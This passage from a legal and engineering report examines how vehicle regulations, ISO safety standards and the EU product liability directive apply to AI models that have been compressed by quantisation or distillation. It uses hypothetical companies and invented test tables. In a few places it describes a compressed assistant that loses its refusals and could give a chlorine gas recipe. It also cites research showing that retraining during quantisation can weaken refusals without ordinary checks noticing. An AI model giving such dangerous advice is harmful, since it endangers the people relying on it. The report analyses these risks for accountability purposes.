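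The draft regulation is the newest and broadest. WP.29 adopted it on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Autonomous Vehicle International expected it to enter into force about a month later, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties object. It covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles.

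Its central requirement is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The manufacturer also needs a safety management system that covers the product's whole life. S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* reports that the tests must be credible and may include simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. Much of the evidence will come from work that C and its suppliers do under engineering standards.

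Compression makes the credibility of simulation especially important. C might drive a simulated car for millions of kilometres in a data centre using A's 16-bit model, which is convenient to run there. The car on the road would use B's 4-bit model or, if C has distilled a smaller student, a different network. C could rely on the simulated kilometres only if it showed that the two versions behave alike or simulated the exact build that goes into the car. The same applies after every update that changes the weights, since a safety case for the old model may not hold for the new one.

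In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules but called them a beginning rather than "the definitive validation of this technology". C has considerable freedom to choose the arguments and tests in its safety case, so much will depend on how critically the authorities review them. An auditor who doesn't ask which numerical precision C used in its simulations could approve a safety case based on the wrong model.

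### The voice assistant in the same car

C's car also has a voice assistant, which runs D's fine-tuned 4-bit version of A's language model. The assistant suggests restaurants, reads out messages and changes the cabin temperature. None of these functions normally needs type approval, so C can replace the assistant's model without an extension. C still has to record the update under Regulation 156, but may simply note that it affects no approved system. If the new model refused fewer requests for dangerous advice, C would not have to report that.

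The position changes if the assistant can affect how the car drives. If the driver can tell it to raise the cruising speed or switch off the lights, C has to assess whether an update affects those systems. The assistant might also share a processor with the driving model. If a long answer from the assistant delays the detection of a cyclist by a fifth of a second, the two systems depend on each other, and C should find this in its checks.

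Under the AI Act, the assistant may face more direct rules than the driving model. The exemption in Article 2(2) covers only high-risk systems in vehicles, and an assistant that offers only convenience is not high-risk, so the Act's transparency rules apply to it. Its provider must make sure that users know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious, and must mark artificial audio and text so that software can recognise them. For systems already on the market before August 2026, the deadline for marking was 2 December 2026.

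These rules do not require anyone to test whether the assistant still refuses dangerous requests after compression. The Cyber Resilience Act excludes cars, which leaves the general duty to supply safe products. If the assistant gave a driver the recipe for chlorine gas, an authority relying on this duty would first have to show that vehicle law does not cover that risk.

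## How automotive safety standards divide the work

Vehicle law makes C responsible for the whole car, but C usually buys the chip, and often the driving model, from other companies. The industry uses technical standards to divide the engineering work. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the four that matter most for AI in cars.

| Document | What it deals with | Status in December 2026 |
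|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Harm from electronics and software that malfunction | Third edition out for a vote |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Harm from a function that works as designed but not well enough | Second edition at an early draft stage |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | How to apply ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI | Due for revision |
| ISO/TS 5083 (2025) | Automated driving at Levels 3 and 4 | Due for revision |

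A Level 3 car drives itself but may prompt the driver to take over, while a Level 4 car needs no driver within its operating limits.

### Why companies follow voluntary standards

None of these documents is law. A carmaker can seek approval without following them, but it would then have to convince the authority in some other way that its methods are sound. An authority or a court may also treat a widely used standard as evidence of how a careful manufacturer works, and a company that ignored it would then have to explain why. Following the standard does not guarantee that a car is safe.

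According to *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019), carmakers expect their suppliers' processes and components to meet ISO 26262, so C can require this of B by contract. C cannot do this with a volunteer who posts a quantised model online. Regulators may also rely on standards. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to refresh the working draft reference document* (2026) records a suggestion to organise part of a UN document on vehicle AI around ideas that recur in international standards.

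### ISO 26262 and integrity levels

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a chip fault that freezes a camera image. It requires a list of what could go wrong with each function of the car and a rating of every hazardous event on three scales. Severity runs from 0 (no injuries) to 3 (survival uncertain), exposure from 1 (a very rare situation) to 4 (a common one), and controllability from 0 (generally controllable) to 3 (difficult or impossible to control).

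Together, the ratings give an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from ASIL A to ASIL D. These letters are unrelated to companies A to D. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the table used to assign the levels. When all three ratings are at least 1, a sum of 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives ASIL B, 9 gives ASIL C and 10 gives ASIL D. A lower sum gives QM, for "quality management", which means that ordinary quality control is enough.

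Suppose the camera image freezes while a car drives itself through a town. Severity scores 3 because someone could die, exposure scores 4 because cars are often in towns, and controllability scores 3 because nobody is watching the road. The sum is 10, so the function needs ASIL D. If a driver is supervising and could normally brake in time, the controllability score falls to 2 and the function needs ASIL C. Higher levels require more rigorous development and testing.

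According to ISO (2026), the draft third edition of the standard does not address the "nominal performance" of electronic systems, meaning how well they work when nothing is broken. This limit is important for compressed models because a detector that runs exactly as programmed but overlooks one pedestrian in fifty is not broken in this sense.

### Chips certified before anyone knows the car

B designs a chip for many customers and can't know how each will use it. ISO 26262 therefore allows B to develop the chip as a "safety element out of context". B assumes requirements, such as that the chip must detect its own faults within 10 milliseconds to ASIL B, and an outside assessor can certify the chip against those assumptions.

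Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026) lists what such a supplier documents, including the integrity level, the timing limits, the safety mechanisms that B expects elsewhere in the car, and B's own safety analyses. B also writes a safety manual that explains how the customer must integrate, configure and test the chip. The chipmaker Microchip states in *Abbreviations and Definitions* that the buyer, as system integrator, must verify and fulfil every assumption about how the chip will be used.

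One such product is aiWare4, aiMotive's processor design for AI. The assessor TÜV Nord certified it to ASIL B, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. A certificate like this gives C good reason to expect that the design will handle hardware faults properly, but it doesn't cover the accuracy of a particular detector running on the chip.

ISO 26262 allows a company to meet a requirement at ASIL D, its strictest safety level, by combining two parts rated at the lower level ASIL B, provided they are sufficiently independent. Two chips that run the same 8-bit detector on the same camera image would not meet that condition, because they would overlook the same pedestrians.

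### Agreeing who does what

When B and C work together on a particular car, they sign a development interface agreement. It names the people responsible for safety at each company, assigns every safety activity to one of the two companies, and lists the documents they must exchange. A draft of the 2018 edition includes a sample agreement, according to the table of contents published by BSI, the British standards body.

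For cars, the agreement partly replaces Article 25(4) of the AI Act, but how well it works depends on its list of tasks. If the list includes "deliver perception software" but doesn't mention quantisation, B may assume that C will compare the model before and after conversion, while C assumes that B already has.

The companies also need to agree on how to handle changes. ISO 26262 requires an impact analysis before a change is made, in which engineers work out which requirements, documents and tests it would affect. Quantisation doesn't change the camera or the detector's purpose, so the requirements can stay as they are, but the old accuracy test results no longer apply to the detector in the car.

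### Whether a quantiser counts as a tool

A faulty development tool can introduce a fault into a car even though the tool is not part of the car, so ISO 26262 has rules on confidence in software tools. The chipmaker Renesas, discussing these rules in connection with AI, notes that they apply to all software tools "incorporated for the development of a system" or its parts. This almost certainly includes the quantiser, which produces the numbers that the car will use, and the compiler.

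The company using a tool asks whether an error in it could affect safety and, if so, how likely the company is to notice. The answers determine the tool's confidence level, as itemis' *Tool qualification* explains. A tool is level 1, and needs no qualification, if its errors can't affect safety or if the company has high confidence that it would detect them. The tool is level 2 if detection is only moderately likely and level 3 if detection is unlikely. Levels 2 and 3 require qualification, which means collecting evidence that the tool is reliable enough for the job. According to the chip designer Arm, a compiler toolchain generally belongs in level 3, a debugger in level 2 and a text editor in level 1.

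The standard therefore allows a quantiser to have errors that are hard to detect, but requires more work when it does. A company could argue for level 1 if it runs the finished model through thorough tests on the actual chip, but not if it only checks whether the file loads, because the useless Ollama files that Patodiya found also loaded and ran normally. Even thorough tests use a sample of road scenes, so a careful company might claim no better than level 2 for an error that appears only at night in the rain.

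Engineers can qualify a tool in four ways:

- by showing that it has worked reliably in earlier use
- by assessing how its maker developed it
- by testing the tool itself
- by using a tool that its maker developed under a safety standard

*Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) used testing to check an existing tool and considered a subset of test cases sufficient because the aim was to show that the tool was accurate, not to cover every case.

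A tool's user is responsible for qualifying it. According to *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (2021), qualification applies only to a specific application, although the tool's maker can supply a kit of documents and test reports. Texas Instruments offers such a kit for its compilers, with an assessment by TÜV Nord. Without this kind of support, qualification can be expensive. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) calls toolchain qualification one of the largest and least discussed costs of certification.

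Qualifying a quantiser, unlike qualifying a compiler, still leaves somebody to decide how much loss of accuracy is acceptable. A compiler should preserve what a program does, so an unexpected difference in the output usually points to an error. A quantiser is supposed to change a model's numbers. If it rounds 0.30 to 0.32 as its manual describes, it has worked correctly, even if the resulting detector misses more pedestrians.

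### ISO 21448 and functions that aren't good enough

ISO 21448 covers this kind of loss under the "safety of the intended functionality", which ISO (2022) defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. An insufficiency can be in the specification, for example if nobody considered people in wheelchairs, or in performance, such as when the detector fails to recognise a dark coat on a wet road. A compressed model's failure to detect pedestrians is usually better described as a performance insufficiency than as a malfunction in the ISO 26262 sense.

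Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip vendor Qualcomm show how a company could overlook such a hazard. Their example is a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. Its software mistakes an ordinary road for the motorway beside it and offers hands-off driving there, although the system can't handle that road. They rate severity, exposure and controllability at 2 each, and the total of 6 makes the function QM under ISO 26262. Under ISO 21448, however, the company still has to examine the remaining risk, because the error could injure someone and the driver might not be able to prevent it. A QM rating in a supplier's agreement with C therefore doesn't mean that the supplier's AI component is harmless.

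C then has to decide how much risk is acceptable. It might require the car to be at least as safe as a competent human driver and turn this into a measurable target, such as Abbaspour and colleagues' example of one undesired event per million kilometres. To show with 95% confidence that a car meets this target, C would need about 3 million kilometres without an event.

Nobody could drive that far on real roads for every new build of a model. C would have to replay old recordings through the new build, use simulation, and explain why some of the earlier evidence still applies. This is hard for a compressed model unless C knows exactly what changed.

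### What the AI documents add

ISO 26262 was developed around software that people write line by line. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018) found that some of the standard's process requirements cannot apply to software that learns from data. Engineers can review a line of code that controls when the brakes act, but they can't work out how a model recognizes a pedestrian by reading its 50 million weights. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) reviewed every requirement in the standard's software part to see which could be adapted.

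ISO/PAS 8800 now provides guidance specific to AI. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a study of software that estimates a battery's remaining charge, applies ISO/PAS 8800 to the AI system and its model and keeps ISO 26262 for the conventional parts. ISO 21448 also applies to functions with complex sensors, such as pedestrian detection.

Engineers first derive safety requirements for the AI component from the hazards of the whole function. For the software that recognises motorways, Abbaspour and colleagues propose that at least 99% of its classifications be correct, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. The software has to calculate a confidence score at least five times a second, or 180,000 times in ten hours. If each score led to a classification, an error rate of 1% would allow 1,800 false classifications in that time, so a supplier that tested only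 the percentage could far exceed the limit of one.

Each requirement must also be traceable to the data that supports it, and vice versa. If the detector has to find pedestrians at night, its developer needs enough night images to train and test it. The same reasoning should apply to the images used to calibrate a quantised model.

Engineers then test the AI component alone and as part of the larger system. After the car goes on sale, the manufacturer monitors how the AI performs. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800 requires re-approval of any modified AI system before it returns to operation. Replacing a 16-bit model with a 4-bit one would count as a modification even if nobody retrained it.

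ISO/PAS 8800 has no clause devoted to compression or to the gap between the trained and the deployed model. But ISO (2024) gives the trained model as an example of an AI element within the vehicle, and the model in the vehicle is the compressed one. A safety argument based only on tests of the original model would therefore be hard to defend.

Distillation is less straightforward. The document does not cover the development of AI elements that are not part of the vehicle, so it excludes a teacher model that stays in a data centre. But the teacher's answers become the student's training data, so the rules on data should apply to them. A carmaker that distils a student from Alpamayo would need to check those answers for gaps, such as too few examples of cyclists at dusk.

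ISO/TS 5083 applies these ideas to complete automated driving systems. ISO (2025) intends it for everyone involved, including component suppliers, carmakers and regulators. It includes an annex on AI and a section on managing changes once the cars are in use.

### One detector from training to the road

Suppose A, a supplier of camera systems, trains a pedestrian detector with 32-bit weights. A uses B's toolchain to convert the detector to 8 bits and compile it for B's chip, which has an ASIL B certificate. C installs the camera system in a car and connects it to the emergency brakes.

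The toolchain has to convert both the detector's weights and its intermediate results to 8 bits. It runs A's calibration images through the detector and records the largest value in each layer. If the largest value in a layer is 6, the toolchain divides the range from 0 to 6 into 255 steps of about 0.024 each. Suppose A used only daytime images, and headlights at night produce a value of 9 in that layer. The chip cuts it to 6. The detector gives each possible pedestrian a score between 0 and 1, and the car ignores anything below 0.5. A person in a dark coat who scored 0.52 before the conversion might now score 0.48.

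The chipmaker AMD's *Model Accuracy Validation Methodology* describes a sequence of tests that would help A find the cause. The tests first run the original model on an ordinary processor, then the quantised model on an ordinary processor, and finally the quantised model on the AI chip. If the quantised model misses its quality target on the ordinary processor, the fault is in the conversion or the calibration. If it meets the target there but its result on the chip differs by more than 1%, the fault is in the way the chip runs it.

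The next table shows invented results for 20,000 pedestrians, of whom 1,000 wore dark clothing at night.

| Version | Missed, all pedestrians | Missed, dark clothing at night |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, ordinary processor | 400 (2.0%) | 50 (5.0%) |
| 8-bit, ordinary processor | 460 (2.3%) | 95 (9.5%) |
| 8-bit, B's chip | 480 (2.4%) | 99 (9.9%) |

The chip passes AMD's 1% check, and the overall figure has risen by only 0.4 percentage points. But the detector now misses almost twice as many people in dark clothing at night, and the conversion caused nearly all of that increase. If C's specification allows 6% in these conditions, the detector A trained meets it, but the converted one in the car does not.

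Missing a person in one image does not necessarily cause an accident, because the camera takes many images a second. If the misses were independent, the 8-bit detector would miss the same person three times in a row only about once in 1,000 cases. But the same coat under the same street lamp produces similar numbers in every image, so the detector is likely to miss that person repeatedly.

The conversion affects several assumptions, and each needs a check by the company that is able to make it.

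| Assumption | Why it may fail | Who checks it | What evidence passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's accuracy tests describe the detector in the car | A tested 32-bit weights | A repeats the tests at 8 bits on B's chip | A gives C the results for each condition as well as the average |
| The calibration images resemble real roads | A used only daytime images | A adds night images, converts the model again and retests it | A tells C what the images contain |
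| B's toolchain suits this detector | B's qualification kit may cover an older version or other types of layer | A compares its own use with the kit | B gives A the kit and a list of known faults |
| B's chip suits this car | B assumed that other software would react to the chip's fault signals | A simulates faults in the camera unit, and C does so in the car | B gives A and C the safety manual |
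| The car brakes in time | C based its calculations on the 32-bit detector | C repeats its track tests and replays recordings | C tells A about failures and adds the results to its safety case |

A should also make sure it tests the right build. NVIDIA's notes for its in-car software describe a network that compiles as a standard build but fails as a safety build because nobody specified the precision of each layer. If A fixed this by changing the precision of a few layers, the final detector would differ from the one it had tested.

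An outside inspection could catch such a mistake. NVIDIA runs an accredited laboratory that inspects systems that partners build on its platform against ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800. The laboratory's staff presumably know the platform better than anyone else, but NVIDIA also has a financial interest in selling more chips.

Suppose B later corrects a fault in its toolchain and A converts the same 32-bit detector again. The impact analysis should show that A's original training records and 32-bit results remain valid, while every result for the 8-bit version may no longer hold. A can save work by running both 8-bit builds on the same recordings. If every output matches exactly, A has good reason to keep the old accuracy results. If the outputs differ on 200 images out of a million, engineers can examine those 200 and decide which tests to repeat.

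### Models without a written specification

This procedure requires a testable specification, such as a limit of 6% on missed pedestrians at night. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes a company has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into measurable targets for the AI component. It argues that this assumption does not hold for Level 3 systems.

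The translation is difficult because the risk depends on how the parts work together. C can tolerate a fairly high miss rate for the camera if radar reliably finds the pedestrians the camera misses, but the same rate could be far too high if heavy rain weakens both sensors at once.

General-purpose models make the problem worse. A's language model has no complete list of inputs it must handle or answers it must give. A could write a safety manual for a pedestrian detector that states the assumed camera height and car speed, but it can hardly do this for a model that others might build into anything from a recipe app to a van.

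A driving model like Alpamayo has a narrower purpose, but it does not necessarily report each pedestrian before deciding how to drive. C can specify how the whole car should behave, such as stopping for anyone in the road, and test whether it does. But if the car fails after quantisation, C may be unable to tell whether A's training or B's rounding caused the failure, because neither company had a separate requirement to meet. The development interface agreement can divide tasks between the companies, but it can't supply the missing requirement.

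The revisions under way may help only in part. UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted that the third edition would adapt the software part to machine learning and appear in 2027. According to ISO, the draft of that part still includes specifying software safety requirements as a development step. In October 2026, ISO registered the first two parts of a new ISO 8800 series. ISO (2026) describes Part 2 as general requirements for any AI technology, which later parts can refine for particular methods. A DIN project, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* (2026), began in June and could give carmakers better ways to measure what a compressed model has lost.

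Until then, C could run a smaller detector with a written specification alongside the driving model and let the detector apply the brakes if the planned path leads towards a person. ISO/PAS 8800 expressly covers AI that serves as a safety mechanism. C could then test the detector against clear limits after every conversion. It would still have to show that the driving model does not create dangers that braking cannot prevent, such as swerving into another lane.

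## Who pays when an adapted product causes harm

C can follow every standard, test the finished product thoroughly and still sell something that injures a person. Product liability law determines who then has to pay, and the main EU law is about to change. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, while a 1985 directive continues to cover older ones. The new directive originally applied to products placed on the market "after 9 December" and the old one covers only products from before that date, so neither would have covered a product first sold on 9 December. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected this in May by changing the wording to "after 8 December".

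Under the directive, the victim has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered harm and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires. The directive expressly counts software as a product, and recital 13 includes AI systems, whether they run on a device or in the cloud.

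### Which harms count

The directive lets people, but not companies, claim compensation for death and injury, including medically recognised damage to mental health. They can also claim for the loss of private data and for damage to property, unless the owner uses the property only for work. States may not cap the compensation, and victims no longer have to bear the first €500 of property damage. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) highlights the €500 change for Austrian software makers.

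Compressed models can also cause harms outside this list. Recital 24 excludes purely financial loss, invasions of privacy and discrimination, so the directive gives no claim to someone who loses money to a phishing email written by a 4-bit model, or who only receives a stereotyped answer from a 3-bit model. It does cover the patient whose monitor fails to report a fall in oxygen and the family that breathes chlorine gas after following the home assistant's recipe.

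C might object that the recipe is only information. In *Krone* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its column wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. Recital 13 of the new directive also excludes information, such as the content of an e-book. But C's speaker generates its answers by running software, which the same recital describes as "capable of causing damage through its execution". The family could therefore argue that the defect lies in the model and not in a text that C published.

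### Which countries are ready

The directive takes effect through national laws, which all 27 member states must pass by 9 December 2026. In September, Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), of the law firm Reed Smith, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve more countries had drafts, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

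Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, has since passed the law, according to a press release from the week of 8 October, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, gives 8 October as the scheduled date of the final vote. Austria still had no government bill on 4 December, Januschewsky reports, although the public consultation on a draft had ended three weeks earlier.

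A patient in a country that misses the deadline can't rely on the directive alone against C, because directives do not impose duties directly on private companies. National courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive where they can, but they cannot rewrite that law. Patients in different countries with the same injury from the same monitor could therefore have different rights in January 2027.

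### Whom the victim can sue

Article 8 lists the possible defendants. The first is the manufacturer of the product, which includes any company that sells it under its own name. It is also liable for defective components that it built in or allowed someone else to add. The component's manufacturer is liable too if the component made the product defective.

If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If there is neither, a company that stores and ships the product can be liable. A shop is liable only if nobody can identify one of these companies in the EU and the shop doesn't name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request. The same rule applies to an online marketplace that presents the product as if the marketplace itself were selling it.

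A component can be intangible, so B's file of weights can qualify as one even if a court doubts that a list of numbers is software. Unlike the AI Act's one-third test, the directive doesn't make B's exposure to liability depend on how much computing B used.

### When a modifier counts as the manufacturer

Under Article 8(2), a company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, is liable as its manufacturer. Under Article 4(18), a modification is substantial if it meets the threshold in the safety rules for that product. If those rules set no threshold, the test is essentially the Blue Guide's. The modification must make an unforeseen change to the product's performance, purpose or type, and must also create a new hazard, alter an existing one or increase the risk.

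Because the definition borrows from other laws, it also inherits their differences. The table applies it to three changes made without the manufacturer's consent.

| Change | Test that probably applies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A maintenance firm installs a 4-bit model that omits too many oxygen falls in monitors sold after August 2028 | AI Act | Substantial, so the firm is liable as manufacturer |
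| A firm installs a model in a factory robot that detects people 0.2 seconds later, but no new guard is necessary | Machinery Regulation | Not substantial |
| A reseller installs a model that has lost its refusals in a home speaker | Cyber Resilience Act or the directive's own test | Not substantial under the first, substantial under the second |

In the robot example, an injured worker could be left without a defendant. Recital 39 frees companies from liability for repairs and other work that falls short of a substantial modification. The robot's maker can argue that the defect arose after the sale and that it never agreed to the new model. The worker might still be able to sue whoever produced the 4-bit model, because recital 36 allows claims against the maker of a component that someone else added, if the component is itself a product. Otherwise the worker would have to prove that the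 maintenance firm was careless.

The directive doesn't specify what happens in a case like the speaker's, where the only threshold in safety law concerns a different danger. A court could hold that the Cyber Resilience Act settles the matter, even though its test concerns attackers, not bad advice. It would make more sense to apply the directive's own test, because a cybersecurity rule sets no threshold for the risk that injured the family.

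B distributes a new file under its own name, so it is the manufacturer of that file whether or not quantisation counts as a substantial modification. B could argue that quantisation is one of the "other operations" that, according to recital 39, do not create liability. But that sentence of the recital deals with companies that work on an existing product, such as repairers, and B supplies its own version to anyone who wants it.

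A substantial modification also restarts the period for bringing claims. Claims normally expire ten years after a product reaches the market, or after 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. If a monitor reaches the market in 2028 and a firm substantially modifies it in 2034, people can bring claims over the modified monitor until 2044. An update that is not substantial leaves the original deadline in place.

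### The defences

A company that would otherwise be liable can escape by proving one of the defences in Article 11(1). These are the most relevant to adapted models:

| Article | What the company must prove | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 11(1)(a) | It never released the product to the market or brought it into use | B shows that C used an unreleased test file |
| 11(1)(c) | The defect probably arose after the product reached the market | A shows that its 16-bit model reliably reported falls in oxygen |
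| 11(1)(e) | Scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect | C shows that no known method could have revealed the fault |
| 11(1)(f) | A component maker shows that the defect comes from the product's design or from the product maker's instructions | B shows that C insisted on 3 bits to save on memory |
| 11(1)(g) | A modifier shows that the defect lies in a part its modification did not affect | A maintenance firm shows that a loose sensor caused the omission |

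The last defence is much less useful to a firm that replaced the model than to one that changed one screen. Quantisation changes nearly every weight, so the firm could hardly point to a part of the model it left unchanged. It would have to show that the fault lay in the sensor, the screen or another separate part.

The defence in point (f) depends on who made which choice. If C ordered 3-bit quantization against B's advice, B has a good argument. If C only set a memory limit, and B chose the method and the calibration text, the defect is harder to blame on C. B would be wise to keep a written record of C's instructions.

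Obeying the law is a defence only if the legal requirement itself caused the defect, so a certificate or type approval is not enough. C can't rely on a warning either, because under recital 31 a warning does not make a defective product safe. For example, a line at the bottom of the screen telling nurses to check the raw readings would not excuse a summary that regularly leaves readings out.

### Why makers stay liable for their updates

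The defence in point (c) made sense for products that the manufacturer could not change after sale. C can change the monitor's model years later, so Article 11(2) removes the defence when the defect comes from something within the manufacturer's control. This includes software, updates, substantial modifications and the lack of updates needed to keep the product safe.

A manufacturer has control if it supplies the software or consents to someone else supplying it. Recital 50 gives the example of a smart television advertised with a video app that the owner has to download from another company. If the app is defective, the television's maker and the app's maker are both liable. By the same reasoning, C is liable if it advertises D's app as part of the monitor and a later update from D makes the summaries worse. A manufacturer does not consent to other companies' apps merely by making it technically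 possible to install them.

A manufacturer also has control as long as it can supply updates. A literal reading of this could undermine the rule on modifiers. C can update every connected monitor, so a maintenance firm could argue that its own unauthorised change was within C's control and that only C is liable. A court would probably reject this argument, because recital 39 bases the rule on the responsibility of whoever made the change.

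C can avoid liability for a missing update if it offered the update and the owner did not install it. The directive does not require C to supply updates. But if C learns that its 4-bit model omits too many drops in oxygen and does nothing, it cannot defend itself by showing that the monitor seemed safe when it was new.

### The open-source exclusion

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who quantises A's model and posts the result is therefore not liable. If C builds that file into its monitor, recital 15 makes C, not the volunteer, liable for the file's defects.

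A company that publishes a model for free may still be acting commercially. Recital 14 mentions software supplied for a price or in exchange for personal data, but the general definition of supply includes free products. B gives away its 4-bit model to sell its chips, which looks like a commercial activity. A is probably exempt if it is a university that releases weights for research, but it may not be if it is a company that uses free weights to attract customers to a paid service.

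The recital also describes open-source software as software whose source code is openly shared. Many developers release a model's weights but not its training code or data. It is unclear whether such a model qualifies, and a licence that restricts who may use the model would make it harder for A to claim the exclusion.

### A €300,000 injury

C sells its bedside monitor in 2029 with D's summary app built in, and the app runs a 4-bit model from B that D has fine-tuned. One morning the summary leaves out a fall in oxygen. The nurse sees another patient first, and the delay causes a lasting injury. Treatment, lost income and compensation for pain come to €300,000. (The directive leaves it to national law whether and how far victims receive money for pain.)

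| Company | Whether the patient can claim the full €300,000 from it | Its best argument |
|---|---|---|
| C | Yes, even if the only defect is in the model | The monitor was as safe as the public is entitled to expect |
| D | Yes, as the maker of a defective component | The defect came from C's design or instructions |
| B | Yes, if its 4-bit model was itself defective | Nobody should expect a general model to be fit for monitoring patients |
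| A | Only if it released the model commercially and the defect was already in its weights | The open-source exclusion applies, or the defect arose later |

Under Article 12, companies liable for the same harm can be liable "jointly and severally", which means the patient can demand the entire sum from any one of them but can collect it only once. The patient can therefore sue C alone, without finding out whether A's training, B's rounding or D's fine-tuning caused the omission. C also can't reduce the sum by blaming the nurse, because the directive allows a reduction for the victim's own fault but not for a third party's.

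B has a serious argument, because a court judges a component by its foreseeable use and by how its maker presents it. If B's catalogue shows the model summarising recipes, a patient has little reason to expect it to meet hospital standards. The argument is weaker if B's engineers spent months fitting the model to C's monitor, because they knew what it was for. A could make the same argument more convincingly, because it may never have heard of C.

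Article 15 prohibits contracts from limiting a company's liability to the injured person, so none of the four companies can rely on a licence or disclaimer against the patient. An open-source licence that supplies the model "as is" affects only claims between the companies.

After paying, C can seek reimbursement from the other liable companies under Article 14, but national law decides how they share the cost. C will need evidence of what each company contributed to the harm. For example, an expert could run the night's readings through each version of the model 100 times and count how often the summary omits the fall.

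| Version | Omissions in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| A's 16-bit original | 2 |
| B's 4-bit version | 29 |
| A's original with D's fine-tuning | 20 |
| B's 4-bit version with D's fine-tuning, as sold | 60 |

D could argue that its fine-tuning adds only 18 omissions to the original and that B's rounding then adds 40. B could count in the other order, so that the rounding adds 27 and the fine-tuning 31. Both calculations are correct. They differ because the two changes together cause 13 more omissions than the sum of what each causes alone, and the directive has no rule for dividing responsibility for those 13.

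Suppose a court assigns 45% of the damages to B and 35% to D, and leaves C with 20% because C's screen hid the raw readings. C recovers €135,000 from B and €105,000 from D, and bears €60,000 itself. If D is bankrupt, German law, for example, divides D's share among the remaining debtors. If B and C split that €105,000 in proportion to their own shares, B would pay about €72,700 and C about €32,300, bringing C's final cost to about €92,300.

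C may also have given up its claim against D in advance. Article 12(2) allows a manufacturer to agree not to recover from a software supplier that was a micro or small enterprise when it placed its software on the market. If C did so, it would bear D's €105,000 as well as its own €60,000. In June, Covington's blog Inside Privacy reported that the German and Slovak drafts left this provision out. The German government considered it unnecessary because companies can already make such agreements under contract law.

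These waivers may matter a great deal to D. A start-up with ten employees can be liable to a patient for the whole €300,000 even if it wrote only the summary app. A waiver would protect D from C, but the patient could still sue D directly. Januschewsky, who develops an app with AI tools, argues that the liability law matters more than the AI Act for small firms that build their own software.

If the defect was in A's original weights and the open-source exclusion applies, C cannot recover from A under Article 14, because A was never liable to the patient. The same is true if C used a volunteer's quantised file. C therefore bears the whole risk of defects in the model it downloaded for free.

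An insurer will often be the first company to pay. A pedestrian hit by a car normally claims from the car's insurer, and a patient's health insurer pays for treatment. Article 5 allows an insurer that takes over a victim's rights after paying to sue under the directive. Insurers handle many similar accidents and can afford to hire experts, so they may be the first to compare a compressed model with its original in court.

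### Whether a loss of safety is still undiscoverable

C might argue that nobody could have known what compression would do to its model. This defence, in Article 11(1)(e), is often called the development risk defence and is hard to meet. Under recital 52, the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, and what C itself knew is irrelevant. Advocate General Tesauro, who advised the Court of Justice in a 1997 case about the old directive, gave research by an academic in Manchuria, published only in Chinese in a local journal, as an example of knowledge that might not count as accessible.

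The studies of compression are freely available online in English. Chen and colleagues showed in 2025 that retraining a model on ten harmless conversations during quantisation could weaken its refusals, and Kadadekar showed in 2026 that ordinary quality checks can miss such a loss. These findings probably make the defence very weak for the home assistant, though this is an inference, since no court has yet applied the new directive. A company that shipped a 4-bit model without testing its refusals could have discovered the loss with a few hundred prompts.

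C could point to experiments such as those by Prosvirnin and colleagues, in which 4-bit models stayed as safe as the originals. But mixed results are a reason to test each model, and they don't show that a loss of safety in a particular model is impossible to find. Proving that the rest of the industry checked only perplexity wouldn't help C either, because the defence depends on what existing knowledge made it possible to find, not on what companies usually did.

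The studies are less directly relevant to the monitor or a car, because none of them measured omitted readings or missed pedestrians after compression. But the defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, and C could have replayed old recordings without relying on published research. If the 4-bit model omits one oxygen fall in 500, a test with 10,000 recorded falls would reveal about 20 omissions. C would have a better argument if the fault appeared only once in a million falls, because that test would have only about a 1% chance of revealing it.

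If C can still update a product, the defence also depends, under recital 52, on the state of knowledge throughout the period of control. A study published in 2031 could therefore defeat the defence for a monitor sold in 2029, at least for injuries that happen after publication.

Countries may abolish the defence for some products or keep existing rules that exclude it. According to Inside Privacy, nine of the ten published national texts kept it in some form, including the German and Dutch drafts. Finland's did not, so C could be liable there even for a defect that nobody could have found.

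### Why missing tests can hurt a defendant

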